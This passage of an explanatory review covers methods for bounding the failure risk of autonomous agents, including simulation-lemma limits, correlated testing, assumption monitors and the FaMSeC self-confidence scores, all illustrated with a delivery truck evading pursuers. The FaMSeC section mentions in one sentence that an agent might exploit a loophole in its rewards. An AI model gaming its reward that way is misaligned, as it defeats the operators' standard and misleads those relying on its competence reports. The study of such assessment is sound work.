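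Suppose a simulated truck and a real truck start in the same state and follow the same policy. We can pair their random outcomes so that, whenever they are in the same state, they take different steps with probability at most η. By the union bound, they diverge within T steps with probability at most Tη. If they don't diverge, either both fail or neither does, so their probabilities of failing within T steps differ by at most Tη.

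The simulation lemma in reinforcement learning is a closely related result about expected rewards. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove the version for whole paths and use it to decide when a learned model is accurate enough to block unsafe actions. In verification, *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives a tight bound of this kind for Markov chains that behave almost alike over a finite number of steps.

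The linear limit Tη is slightly too high because it keeps counting trucks that have already parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the two distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of it, so the difference is at most

1 − (1 − η)ᵀ.

For 100 steps this gives 9.5 percentage points instead of the linear formula's 10. For 2,000 steps it gives 86 instead of a meaningless 200.

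Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller limit holds in general. In a version of their example, the simulated truck is never captured, but the real one has a 0.1% chance of capture at every step, or 9.5% over 100 steps. A million simulated deliveries would include no captures and give a 95% upper limit of 0.0003% on the capture probability. More simulation would only lower that limit.

Reducing η takes real data. To keep the simulator's error below one percentage point over 100 steps, η must be at most 0.0001. If the only possible error is a capture the simulator omits, and its risk is the same at every step, 29,956 real steps without a capture are enough at 95% confidence. But that is about 300 real deliveries, and 299 without a capture would support a 1% limit without any simulator. The simulator reduces real driving only if the same data can support claims about several policies or routes.

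If the simulator could be wrong in any direction, many more observations are needed. The number that Goodall and Belardinelli need for each state and action grows with the square of T divided by the permitted error. Establishing η = 0.0001 for a single state and action with three possible next states takes about 240 million observations, by a standard inequality of the kind they use.

### When the limit is too pessimistic

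Many simulator errors have little effect on safety. Suppose the stuck truck's real chances of arrival and delay in each step are 89% and 9%, instead of the simulated 90% and 8%. η is then 0.01, and the formula gives an upper bound of 9.6 percentage points on the difference over ten steps, but the capture probability rises only from 2.17% to 2.20%.

One reason is that most deliveries end after a single step and cannot go wrong after that. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) similarly notes that its bounds approach 1 over time, although the true difference is usually much smaller.

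The formula also uses the worst error in any state, however rarely the truck visits it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the simulation lemma that instead averages the error over the states and actions that occur in the model. If the simulator is off by 0.01 in fog and exact elsewhere, and the truck spends 10% of its steps in fog, the average error is 0.001, and the limit over 100 steps falls from 63 percentage points to 10.

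Over unlimited time, even a tiny error in a probability can change the answer completely. A coin tossed forever will eventually land on heads with probability 1 if each toss has even a tiny fixed chance of heads, but with probability 0 if heads is impossible. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes the same problem for two nearly identical states, only one of which can reach a goal.

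Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by assuming that danger becomes apparent within a known number of steps. The assumption is reasonable for a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time, because it will crash within seconds. It would be harder to justify for slow brake wear.

### When runs share a hidden cause

Suppose storms occur on 10% of days. The pursuer catches the truck in 30% of deliveries during a storm and never in other weather. The overall capture probability is 3%, above the 2% limit. The operator makes 150 real deliveries and accepts the truck if it is never caught.

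The stated error limit is 5% however the 150 deliveries are scheduled. If they take place on 150 separate days with independent weather, this truck passes about 1% of the time. If the operator makes 15 deliveries a day for ten days, the truck passes 35% of the time, because there is a good chance of no storm on any of those days. If all 150 take place on the same day, it passes 90% of the time.

We can express the loss as an effective sample size. With m deliveries per day and a correlation ρ between deliveries on the same day, n deliveries give about as precise an estimate of the capture rate as

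n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is about 0.28, so 150 deliveries over ten days are worth about 31. Making more deliveries on the same ten days could never raise this above 36.

The results would not reveal the problem, because 150 clean deliveries in good weather look the same whether or not the truck is safe in a storm. Assuming independence clearly makes the safety claim too optimistic here, and a central question in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) is whether it does the same to software reliability claims.

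A simulator can draw new weather for every run, which makes the runs independent. Its storms must also be as frequent and dangerous as real ones. With real deliveries, the operator can spread the runs over many days or test each kind of weather separately. Requiring 149 clean runs in storms and another 149 in other weather would keep the error below 5% if the runs within each kind of weather are independent. This only works for causes the operator has thought of. A cause that persists within a run can also break the Markov property, as glare could in the TaxiNet study.

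### What operating data can reveal

Some broken assumptions show up during operation. For example, the operator can record how often the pursuer gains on the truck and compare that rate with the simulator's. But the records cover only the actions the truck takes.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells out of a product and so cannot tell whether it could have sold more. The paper proves that if conditions change for a combination of state and action that never occurs, the collected data cannot reveal the change.

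If a truck always takes the highway, its records contain nothing about whether the back road has become more dangerous. This gap does not matter while the truck keeps the same policy, but it does when the operator uses the simulator to choose a new one. Sending a few trucks down the back road would provide the data, but Parikh and colleagues show that such trials reduce performance whenever the untried action is worse and nothing has changed.

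### Confidence composition

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines checks on several assumptions into a single probability. Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula for when the result applies. For example, a vehicle may be safe if it is in a state from which verification succeeded *and* it moves and senses as the model describes. With two redundant sensors, the formula might require that one *or* the other works.

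Each assumption then gets a monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds from the observations so far. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate the monitors on runs where they know whether the assumption held, so that when a monitor's estimate is 80%, the assumption should hold about 80% of the time. The simplest way to estimate the probability that two assumptions both hold is to multiply their monitors' estimates, so 90% and 80% give 72%.

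There is a proven limit on how overconfident the product can be. If neither monitor is ever off by more than five percentage points, a combined report of 95% means there is at least a 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, probability that both assumptions hold. A combined report of 50% guarantees a probability of only 20%. Verification has shown that the system is safe when both assumptions hold, so these lower limits also apply to safety.

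They also bound the average calibration error, the typical gap between the reported probability and the actual frequency. If the two monitors are never off by more than five points and their reports have a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound for the product is about 19 points. To apply this bound to safety, they add an allowance for runs that stay safe even though an assumption fails or the model does not cover them. Low confidence is misleading in those runs.

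The proofs cover only two assumptions and require them to be independent once the combined report is known. For "and", dependence matters little when confidence is high. If each assumption holds with probability 90%, the product is 81%, and the true probability can't be below 80% however they are related. For "or", the error from ignoring dependence can be serious. Two independent sensors that each work 90% of the time give a 99% chance that at least one works, but if they always fail together, the chance is only 90%.

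Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. One was an underpowered car that had to build up speed and reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for 30 seconds. There was a 33% chance that one of the vehicle's fins would get stuck. They collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

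The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher report than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Monitor | Car: average error | Car: ranking | Underwater vehicle: average error | Underwater vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 28.5 points | 70% | 11.1 points | 80% |
| Model only | 24.1 points | 67% | 23.9 points | 66% |
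| Product of both | 12.9 points | 78% | 10.7 points | 82% |
| Logistic regression on both | 12.9 points | 76% | 7.9 points | 83% |

On both systems, the product did better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression had an advantage because it learned how to combine the monitors from data on both together, whereas the product lets engineers develop each monitor separately.

An average error of more than ten points is still far too large to check a 2% limit. The product overstated safety by about 18 points on both systems in its worst range of reports. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car. The car's model monitor had become more cautious on average, but less so when it reported 90% or more. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the reports as early warnings, which seems about right for errors of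 this size.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues) uses past runs instead of formal verification to learn how broken assumptions affect performance. The designer lists what the robot's algorithms assume, such as that the camera image is up to date and the wheels turn at the expected speed, and writes a checker for each assumption. Other checkers measure progress, such as average speed. The method then finds the past moments whose checker results are most similar to the current ones and compares how long the rest of the task took with how long the planner expected.

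Suppose a robot has 300 seconds to finish a task. It has used 60, and its planner estimates that the rest will take another 100. In seven of the ten most similar past moments, the rest of the task took 1.5 times as long as planned, and in the other three it took three times as long. The predicted total times are 210 and 360 seconds. If all ten moments count equally, the robot reports a 70% chance of success.

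Cao and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot looking for its charger, a second simulated robot in a grid maze, and a real robot arm arranging nine blocks on a table. The first robot made 41 runs in each of four mazes, with varying camera faults and wheel problems. The rate of detected violations correlated with completion time, with coefficients from 0.778 to 0.890 depending on the maze. After training on two mazes, the method could distinguish successful from unsuccessful runs in the other two. For the robot arm, they used 30 runs for training and 30 for testing.

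By halfway through the allowed time, the method separated successes from failures well in all three studies. The assumption checkers generally did so earlier than the progress checkers. They also responded faster when conditions changed during a run, as long as the new conditions resembled some in the training data.

When the researchers damaged the first robot's wheels more severely than in any training run, the checkers detected the violations, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time while driving in circles. In another test, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The checker for unexpected movement did not work properly, so the assumption checkers alone still predicted success. The progress checkers detected the problem after 30 to 40 seconds.

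The method also takes a lot of work. For the first robot, the assessment code had more than 2,700 lines, while the task algorithms had about 1,100. Smaller sets of checkers worked nearly as well after the first tenth of the allowed time, so designers may be able to leave some out. The predicted probabilities have no formal guarantee, and the wheel test shows how far off they can be outside the training data.

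### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

A guarantee may establish very little if it depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The usual defense is that it at least shows where the remaining doubt lies, which can help in deciding what to improve.

Suppose one simulator in ten is so inaccurate that it passes every bad truck, and the others are accurate. A test at 95% confidence then passes up to 14.5% of bad trucks. Raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces this to 10.1% but requires 2.3 times as many runs. Halving the share of inaccurate simulators instead reduces it to 9.8% at 95% confidence, without any extra runs. Someone who looked only at the confidence level would run more simulations rather than improve the simulators.

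But the one-in-ten figure is invented, and an operator would rarely have a reliable one. The objection is therefore right about safety claims that quote a confidence level without the assumptions behind it. The reply is strongest when the assumptions are easier to check than the claim. The operator can easily make simulated runs independent by drawing fresh random numbers for each. But showing that a simulator is accurate to within 0.0001 per step can take as many real deliveries as testing the truck directly, and then the conditional guarantee adds little.

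## What is a machine self-confidence indicator, and how is it computed?

The guarantees so far are mainly for engineers and regulators, but the dispatcher who approves or cancels each delivery needs something easier to use. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2019) distinguishes "hard assurances", such as the evidence behind a safety certificate, from "soft assurances", which designers add to influence how much people trust and rely on a machine.

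A machine self-confidence indicator is a soft assurance, a value that the machine computes and reports before a task. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines self-confidence as an agent's "perceived ability to achieve assigned goals", after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, its reasoning and its ability to carry out its plans.

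### From hand-set values to computed ones

Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes introduced the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015. In their approach, designers decided how confident the machine should be in each situation and entered the values by hand, and a display showed the values to the supervisor. This gives the supervisor an expert's judgement, but only for situations the expert thought of.

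In the same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium titled *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*. Its papers cover systems ranging from robots that pick parts out of bins to software that gauges its own understanding of language. One paper, by Kuter and Miller, proposed searching for events that could defeat a plan and checking how easily the plan could be repaired. This method requires a fixed store of knowledge about the task, so it suits only well-understood environments.

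Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller went further in 2016 by combining the probability of success with its sensitivity to uncertain data. In the earlier ten-junction example, the truck's capture risk could be anything from 1.6% to 11%, so on this view the truck should be less confident than if the risk were known precisely.

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) also dates from 2016, when Aitken, Ahmed and others proposed five factors and a way to compute one of them. The 2018 paper added a way to compute a second. Israelsen and colleagues, whose work is the source of the doughnut truck, published the fullest account in 2025. The five factors are listed below.

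| Factor | What it asks about the truck | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Do the likely results meet the dispatcher's standard? | Computed and tested |
| Solver quality | Is the policy as good as a trusted planner's? | Computed and tested |
| Model quality | Do real movements match the truck's model? | Statistical tests exist, but need records of real runs |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the model describe the task the user wants done? | Partial methods for checking rewards |
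| Past experience | What happened on similar tasks before? | Ideas only |

Past experience can include other vehicles' records. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and instead wait for them in places that are hard to escape. The truck's model would not include this change, but another company's drivers might already have noticed it.

Assumption-alignment tracking checks each design assumption separately, whereas FaMSeC assesses how the assumptions together affect the agent's planning and performance. FaMSeC does not yet have a settled method for combining its five factors into one overall value. The simplest options are to report all five side by side or only the lowest.

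### Outcome assessment

To compute this factor, a person first sets a competency standard, z*, which is the lowest acceptable result. The truck then simulates its policy many times and records the total reward z of each run. Two averages summarise the results:

UPM = the average of max(z − z*, 0)

LPM = the average of max(z* − z, 0).

The upper partial moment, UPM, is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the average shortfall, counting runs above the standard as zero. The ratio UPM/LPM can be infinitely large, so a final step maps it to a score between −1 and 1:

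outcome score = (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM).

The score is 1 if some runs exceed the standard and none fall below it, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance. (The published formula also has a parameter that adjusts how steeply the score changes around 0. The version here uses its simplest setting.)

In a published example, the standard is 0 and there are two equally likely results, 25 and −5. The upper partial moment (UPM) is half of 25, or 12.5, and the lower partial moment (LPM) is half of 5, or 2.5. The ratio of UPM to LPM is 5, and the score is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5) = 10/15, or about 0.67.

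Israelsen and colleagues give the truck a reward of 1,000 for arriving and penalties of 1,000 for being captured and 100 for each step on the road. With z* = 0, a delivery is acceptable if the truck arrives within ten steps. If every delivery spends four steps on the road, an arrival is worth 600 and a capture −1,400. With a capture probability of 2%, the UPM is then 588, the LPM is 28 and the outcome score is 0.91.

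They simulated the truck on several road networks, using the best possible policy for each. On one network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the score was negative. On another, escape was impossible and the score was −1. A network with several escape routes gave a much higher score. Since the policies were optimal, the low scores reflected the difficulty of the task.

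The ratio comes from finance, where analysts use it to compare an investment's possible gains and losses. Israelsen and colleagues chose it partly because of cumulative prospect theory. In this theory, people judge risky choices by gains and losses from a reference point, not by final totals. They also weigh losses more heavily than gains, but the version of the ratio used here weighs both equally.

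### Why the score is not a probability of success

The outcome score depends on the size of gains and losses as well as their probability. With a standard of 0, each row of this table gives a score of about 0.67.

| Chance of meeting the standard | Result if met | Result if missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | −198 |
| 50% | 25 | −5 |
| 10% | 450 | −10 |

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different distributions can produce the same score. They still argue that confidence should differ from the probability of success, because a machine that will probably succeed may do so only barely. This is a reasonable aim, since engineers like to see a margin, but the score does not always reflect the margin's size. A policy that beats the standard by a tiny amount in every run scores 1, the same as one that beats it by a wide margin.

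The score is also hard to interpret against a safety limit. The operator's limit is a 2% probability of capture, but doubling that probability to 4% lowers the score only from 0.91 to 0.82. A truck that the pursuer catches in 30% of deliveries scores exactly 0, which FaMSeC treats as neutral.

The score also depends on the rewards the designer chooses. If the designer raises the penalty for capture from 1,000 to 5,000 and the truck's policy stays the same, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.69, although the truck is as safe as before.

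A dispatcher who cares only about the probability of success can use a different version. The general formula raises each gain or shortfall to a power α before averaging, and the version above uses α = 1. With α = 0, every success counts as 1 and every failure as 1, so the ratio becomes the odds of success. The score is then 2P − 1, where P is the probability of success. This is 0.96 for a truck with a 2% capture risk, whatever the rewards are. (Israelsen and colleagues call the α = 0 version the "Omega ratio", but in finance that name normally refers to α = 1.)

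Generalized outcome assessment ranks the possible outcomes instead of assigning them rewards. Suppose the ranks are 1 for capture, 2 for a late arrival and 3 for an arrival on time, with probabilities of 2%, 8% and 90%. If a late arrival is the minimum acceptable outcome, it has a weight of 1 in the upper sum and an arrival on time has a weight of 2, so the upper sum is 0.08 × 1 + 0.90 × 2 = 1.88. Capture is one rank below the minimum, so the lower sum is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The ratio is 94 and the score is 0.98. The user no longer has to choose a reward value for capture, but the method treats the step from late to captured as no larger than the step from on time to late. *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applies this version to an aircraft that relies on machine learning.

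### Solver quality

A solver is the program that computes a policy. On a large road network, the truck would probably use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current position up to a set number of steps, called the depth. Searching deeper or running more simulations can give a better policy but takes longer. Solver quality compares the policy in use with one from a trusted solver, which may need far more computing power than the truck has on board.

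Because running the trusted solver before every delivery would defeat the purpose, Israelsen and colleagues run it in advance on many practice tasks and train a surrogate, a model that predicts its results on new tasks. They used 341 randomly generated road networks. The surrogate consisted of two small neural networks, one predicting the mean of the trusted solver's total reward and the other its spread. Its only inputs were the number of junctions and the probability that the truck moves in the direction it chooses. Israelsen and colleagues note that other features, such as how far the truck and the gang start from the destination, are probably relevant too.

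Before a delivery, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the results with the surrogate's prediction. Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of its own, "candidate" rewards, and μ_t and σ_t those predicted for the trusted solver. If both distributions are bell curves, the Hellinger distance H between them satisfies

H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t/(σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)²/(4(σ_c² + σ_t²))).

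H is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as they stop overlapping. It does not show which solver is better, or whether the difference matters compared with the full range of rewards. The method therefore computes

q = ±H × √(|μ_c − μ_t|/r),

where r is the range of rewards seen in training. The sign is positive if the candidate has the higher mean and negative if it has the lower one. The final score is

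solver score = 2/(1 + e^(−5q)).

The solver score is near 0 when the candidate solver is much worse than the trusted one, 1 when the two do equally well, and near 2 when the candidate is much better. For example, if the trusted solver averages 600 and the candidate 400, both with a standard deviation of 200, and r is 4,000, then H is 0.34, q is −0.077 and the solver score is 0.81.

(The 2025 paper prints the difference between the means the other way round, which would give worse solvers higher scores. The 2018 paper has it the right way round. Both print q/5 in the last formula, but the score then stays close to 1 for any likely q. Using 5q fits the published examples.)

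Israelsen and colleagues first compared solvers without the surrogate. On a network with 13 junctions, searches of depth 6 to 10 performed about equally well, while depths 1 to 3 were much worse than the trusted depth of 9. On a network with 45 junctions, where the trusted depth was 25, only depths 22 and 28 came close to matching it, and depths 7 and 10 did very badly. A truck that had worked well in a small town could use this score to warn that its planner was inadequate for a city.

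On the large network, the shallowest search (depth 1) scored 0.83, better than many deeper ones. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that it didn't look far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate. Searches of depth 4 to 19 detected enough danger to make the truck hold back, which added time penalties.

The bell curves are a serious weakness for safety. In the example with a 2% capture risk, the rewards have a mean of 560 and a standard deviation of 280. A capture, at −1,400, is seven standard deviations below the mean, so under a bell curve it is practically impossible. Two solvers with the same mean and standard deviation get a score of 1 even if their capture risks differ. Israelsen and colleagues admit that the approximation can be "a stretch" for the truck and give a version of the distance that uses histograms.

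### When the policy has not converged

A solver improves its policy step by step, and the policy has converged when further steps no longer change it. If the truck has to leave before then, outcome assessment can mislead the dispatcher.

Israelsen and colleagues show this on the network with several escape routes. With an unconverged policy, every simulated delivery had a negative total reward, so the outcome score was −1. The score was correct for that policy, but it made an easy route look impossible. A dispatcher who saw only this score might cancel the delivery, even though giving the solver more time would have been enough.

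The solver score would show the real cause, so they recommend reporting the two together. The 2018 paper compares solver quality to an athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A good athlete may be too far behind to win, while a poor and naive one may misjudge the game. The outcome score is therefore only as trustworthy as the solver, but a poor outcome score is no reason to doubt the solver score.

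### A study with 255 supervisors

Israelsen tested whether the reports help people make decisions. The 255 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, acted as dispatchers in a simulation. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports that each participant handled 40 randomly assigned deliveries and could only approve or cancel each one. The map showed the destination and where the truck and the gang started. Depending on their group, participants also saw the outcome score, the solver score, both or neither, with each score given as a rating in words instead of a number.

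Participants earned more for each approved delivery that succeeded. They received a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck and a light one for cancelling, so always approving or always cancelling was a poor strategy.

Either report, or both together, strongly improved participants' total scores. The group with both did significantly better than the others. Self-reported trust rose only slightly, and decision time hardly changed. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign, because the task was difficult and the truck often failed.

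People's decisions are better evidence of whether these reports work than their ratings of trust. Israelsen and Ahmed's 2019 survey cites earlier research in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's stated trust without a matching change in how they used the system. They therefore recommend designing these reports to improve people's behaviour towards the machine rather than their feelings about it.

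The study shows that the reports are useful to people who otherwise have only a map, but no group received a plain statement such as "70% chance of arriving", so it is unknown whether the reports are better than that. The deliveries were simulated, so the study did not test how people fare when the truck's model of the world is wrong. Later studies, one with randomly generated reports for comparison and one with a physical robot, had similar results.

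### Checking the indicator against results

A confident report is useful only if it is accurate. For outcome assessment, researchers have checked the underlying forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − actual result)²,

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. On average, a forecaster gets the best Brier score by stating the probability it really believes, so there is no advantage in hedging.

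The Brier score measures how good the truck's forecasts are, not how well it drives. A truck that always predicts capture gets a perfect score of 0 if the gang catches it every time.

The Brier score is also a weak check when failures are rare. If the pursuer catches the truck in 2% of deliveries and the truck correctly forecasts a 98% chance of arriving, its expected Brier score is 0.0196. If it forecasts 99.9%, it understates the capture risk twentyfold, but its expected score is almost the same, at 0.0200. An operator with a 2% limit should compare the forecast directly with the number of captures.

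Israelsen and colleagues also plotted both FaMSeC scores for each of the 341 road networks, along with the outcome of one simulated delivery per network. Deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high. This is encouraging, especially because they fixed the formulas before making the plot, but the deliveries came from the same kind of simulation as the scores.

### Evidence from the agent's own model

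FaMSeC's main weakness is that most of its evidence comes from the agent's own model. Israelsen and colleagues compare the danger to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. If the truck's model leaves out ambushes at the depot, its simulated deliveries will go well and the outcome score will be too high. The solver score will not reveal the omission, because the trusted solver plans with the same model.

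FaMSeC has some protection against this. A low score for model quality would cast doubt on the other factors, but a statistical test of the model needs records of real deliveries, which a truck on a new road network does not have. A person also sets the competency standard, so the truck cannot make itself look better by lowering it. But if the standard refers only to rewards, an agent might learn to exploit a loophole in them.

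Choosing the standard can be difficult. Few dispatchers would know what total reward to demand, and Israelsen and colleagues expect that finding evaluators who know enough to set good, unbiased standards could be a major undertaking.

FaMSeC also assumes that perception is accurate, so it would not account for errors such as TaxiNet's. More generally, Israelsen and colleagues write that an agent can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". They add that FaMSeC's indicators currently lack formal guarantees, and suggest that methods for verifying safety probabilities could help provide them.

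## How could verification put bounds on a self-confidence report?

A FaMSeC score is an estimate from a limited number of simulated runs, but the truck reports it without a margin of error. Israelsen and colleagues describe FaMSeC and formal analysis as complementary approaches that could support a larger scheme for self-assessment. They keep the two apart partly because most users find formal specifications hard to write, and partly because the computation for formal analysis scales badly when outcomes are random, a problem that sampling avoids.

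Their most concrete suggestion is to use formal methods to assess model quality. Even without records of real deliveries, these methods could check whether the truck's model allows it to reach or escape certain places with some minimum probability. This would catch a model that is useless for planning, but not one that gets the pursuer's movements wrong.

Researchers have tested calibrated forecasts of an agent's reward, confidence intervals that combine simulated and real trials, and bounds on how far a policy is from the best one. The method described below joins these to FaMSeC's scores. It is built from known results but has not itself been tested.

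### A calibrated chance of reaching the target

*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) proposes an "autonomy contract". The user chooses a target range for the total reward. The agent then works alone, but must alert the user if its probability of finishing in that range falls below a set level, such as 99%.

The method trains a model to predict the whole distribution of the final reward from the current state, then corrects these predictions using calibration runs. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a new delivery will fall below the dispatcher's standard. If 15% of the calibration runs ended below the 10th percentile the model predicted for them, its predictions were too optimistic, and the corrected chance is about 15%. To find the chance that the reward lands between two values, the method corrects the probability of falling below each value and subtracts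 the smaller from the larger.

Ordinary conformal prediction takes a confidence level and returns a range, but the dispatcher needs the probability of a given range. Guyer and Dietterich show that a popular conformal method can't simply be run in reverse, because its 80% and 90% ranges can be identical. Their version solves this by correcting the probabilities instead of the ends of the range.

They tested it on a small battle in the video game StarCraft 2 and on a simulated river network where an agent controls an invasive tree, the tamarisk. Each test used 10,000 runs, with 2,500 for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and they repeated each test with five random splits of the runs. The target was the middle 80% of final rewards. On average, the reported probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.3 percentage points in StarCraft and 0.4 in the river network.

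These results are good for a target that the agent reaches about 80% of the time, but they are little evidence of how well the method would work for a 2% capture limit, where an error of 1.3 points would be large. Guyer and Dietterich also did not compare their method with the uncorrected model, so it is unclear how much the correction helped.

The guarantee holds on average over states and calibration sets, and it covers one time step at a time, so an agent that checks its forecast at all 57 steps of the battle has 57 chances to be wrong. It also applies only to a threshold drawn at random from the possible outcomes, so when a dispatcher chooses the threshold, the only evidence comes from the experiments.

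### Bounding a yes-or-no outcome

When the dispatcher cares only about success or failure, FaMSeC's outcome score can be 2P − 1, where P is the probability of success. The truck gets a lower bound on the score by replacing its estimate of P with a lower confidence limit.

After 12 captures in 1,000 simulated deliveries, the estimated success rate is 98.8% and the score is 0.976. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the capture probability is 1.94%, so P is at least 98.06% and the score is at least 0.961, with 95% confidence. The operator's 2% limit on the capture probability corresponds to a score of 0.96, so the truck just passes.

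### Bounding gains and shortfalls

The usual outcome score depends on the average gain above the competency standard (UPM) and the average shortfall below it (LPM). If the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, the DKW inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for expected rewards, can bound both averages at once.

Suppose each delivery earns between 0 and 100 points and the standard is 60. In 1,000 simulated runs, the average shortfall is 4 and the average gain is 12. The ratio of gain to shortfall is 3, and the score is (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5.

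At 95% confidence, the DKW band for 1,000 runs is ±0.043. Moving the best 4.3% of the runs to 0 points gives the least favourable distribution within the band. If those runs had scored 100, this adds 60 × 0.043 = 2.6 to the average shortfall and subtracts 40 × 0.043 = 1.7 from the average gain, so the ratio falls to 10.3/6.6, or about 1.6. Moving the worst 4.3% from 0 to 100 gives the most favourable distribution and raises the ratio to 13.7/1.4, or about 9.6.

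The score always rises with the ratio, so the ends of the ratio's range give the ends of the score's range. The truck can report a score between 0.22 and 0.81. The table shows how the range narrows if the averages stay the same.

| Runs | Band | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | 0.54 to unlimited | −0.30 to 1 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | 1.6 to 9.6 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | 2.4 to 3.9 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
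| 100,000 | ±0.004 | 2.8 to 3.3 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

These ranges use only the two averages, so they allow for the best runs having scored 100 and the worst 0. The truck has the full results, so it can compute a narrower range. If 80% of the runs scored 75 and the other 20% scored 40, the averages are still 12 and 4, but the score range for 1,000 runs is 0.27 to 0.63.

The DKW band covers every possible outcome at once, so the same runs give valid bounds for every competency standard. A dispatcher can look at the results, change the standard from 60 to 70 and read off a new range at the same confidence level. Israelsen and colleagues suggest varying the standard to produce a "confidence profile", and a single band would bound the entire profile.

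The band is much less useful when failures are rare but severe. For example, the truck that earns 600 for an arrival and −1,400 for a capture, with a standard of 0, scores 0.91 if the pursuer catches it in 20 of 1,000 simulated deliveries. If the simulator stops every delivery after 20 steps, so that the worst possible total is −3,000, a one-sided 95% band allows for another 3.9% of deliveries to end at −3,000, and the lower limit on the score is 0.59. If 600 and −1,400 are the only possible results, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the capture probability is 2.9%, and the lower limit on the score rises to 0.87.

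There is also a way to avoid bounding the two averages separately. The score is at least s exactly when the average of

(1 − s) × gain − (1 + s) × shortfall

is zero or more. This is the average of one bounded number per run, so the betting methods from the section on sequential tests apply. The truck could then stop simulating as soon as the evidence for a score of at least s is strong enough.

### Allowing for an inaccurate model

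All these ranges describe the simulated truck. If the simulated and real outcome distributions are within a known total variation distance of each other, adding that distance to the band makes it cover the real truck too. A simulator that is off by up to 0.0005 per step could be off by about 0.05 after 100 steps. In the 100-point example, the band grows from ±0.043 to ±0.093, and the score range becomes −0.07 to 1. Even with unlimited simulation, the range would be 0.18 to 0.87.

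Real trials can replace this worst-case allowance with a measured one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run some tasks both in simulation and on a real robot. They average the simulated scores over all tasks, then add a correction, which is the average of the real score minus the simulated score on the tasks run both ways. If 10,000 simulated deliveries average 68 points, and real deliveries score 5 points lower on average than the same deliveries in simulation, the corrected average is 63. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both averages.

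They tested the method, SureSim, on a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. They scored the arm from 0 to 1 on how well it handled each of about 120 other objects. With 60 objects tested both for real and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the average width of the 90% interval was 0.16, compared with 0.187 from real tests alone. By their comparison, matching SureSim's precision without simulation would have taken over a quarter more real testing than SureSim used.

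The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between paired results was 0.72 for this policy. For a second, more general policy it was 0.59, and SureSim still reduced the number of real trials by over 20%. When the team used only the three easier starting positions for the second policy, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not help.

More simulation also stops helping after a while. When Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated objects to produce up to 50,000 additional simulations, the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000. That is as it should be, because by then almost all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired tests.

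The guarantee requires the real and simulated tasks to come from the same distribution. This assumption holds only approximately in the robot experiments, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate collection, which the team filtered to resemble the real ones.

A truck could use SureSim to bound the single average in the formula above, and the resulting limit on its outcome score would apply to real deliveries. But 60 real deliveries are very few when captures are rare. Even if all 60 succeeded, they alone would show only that the capture probability is at most 4.9%.

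### Bounding solver quality

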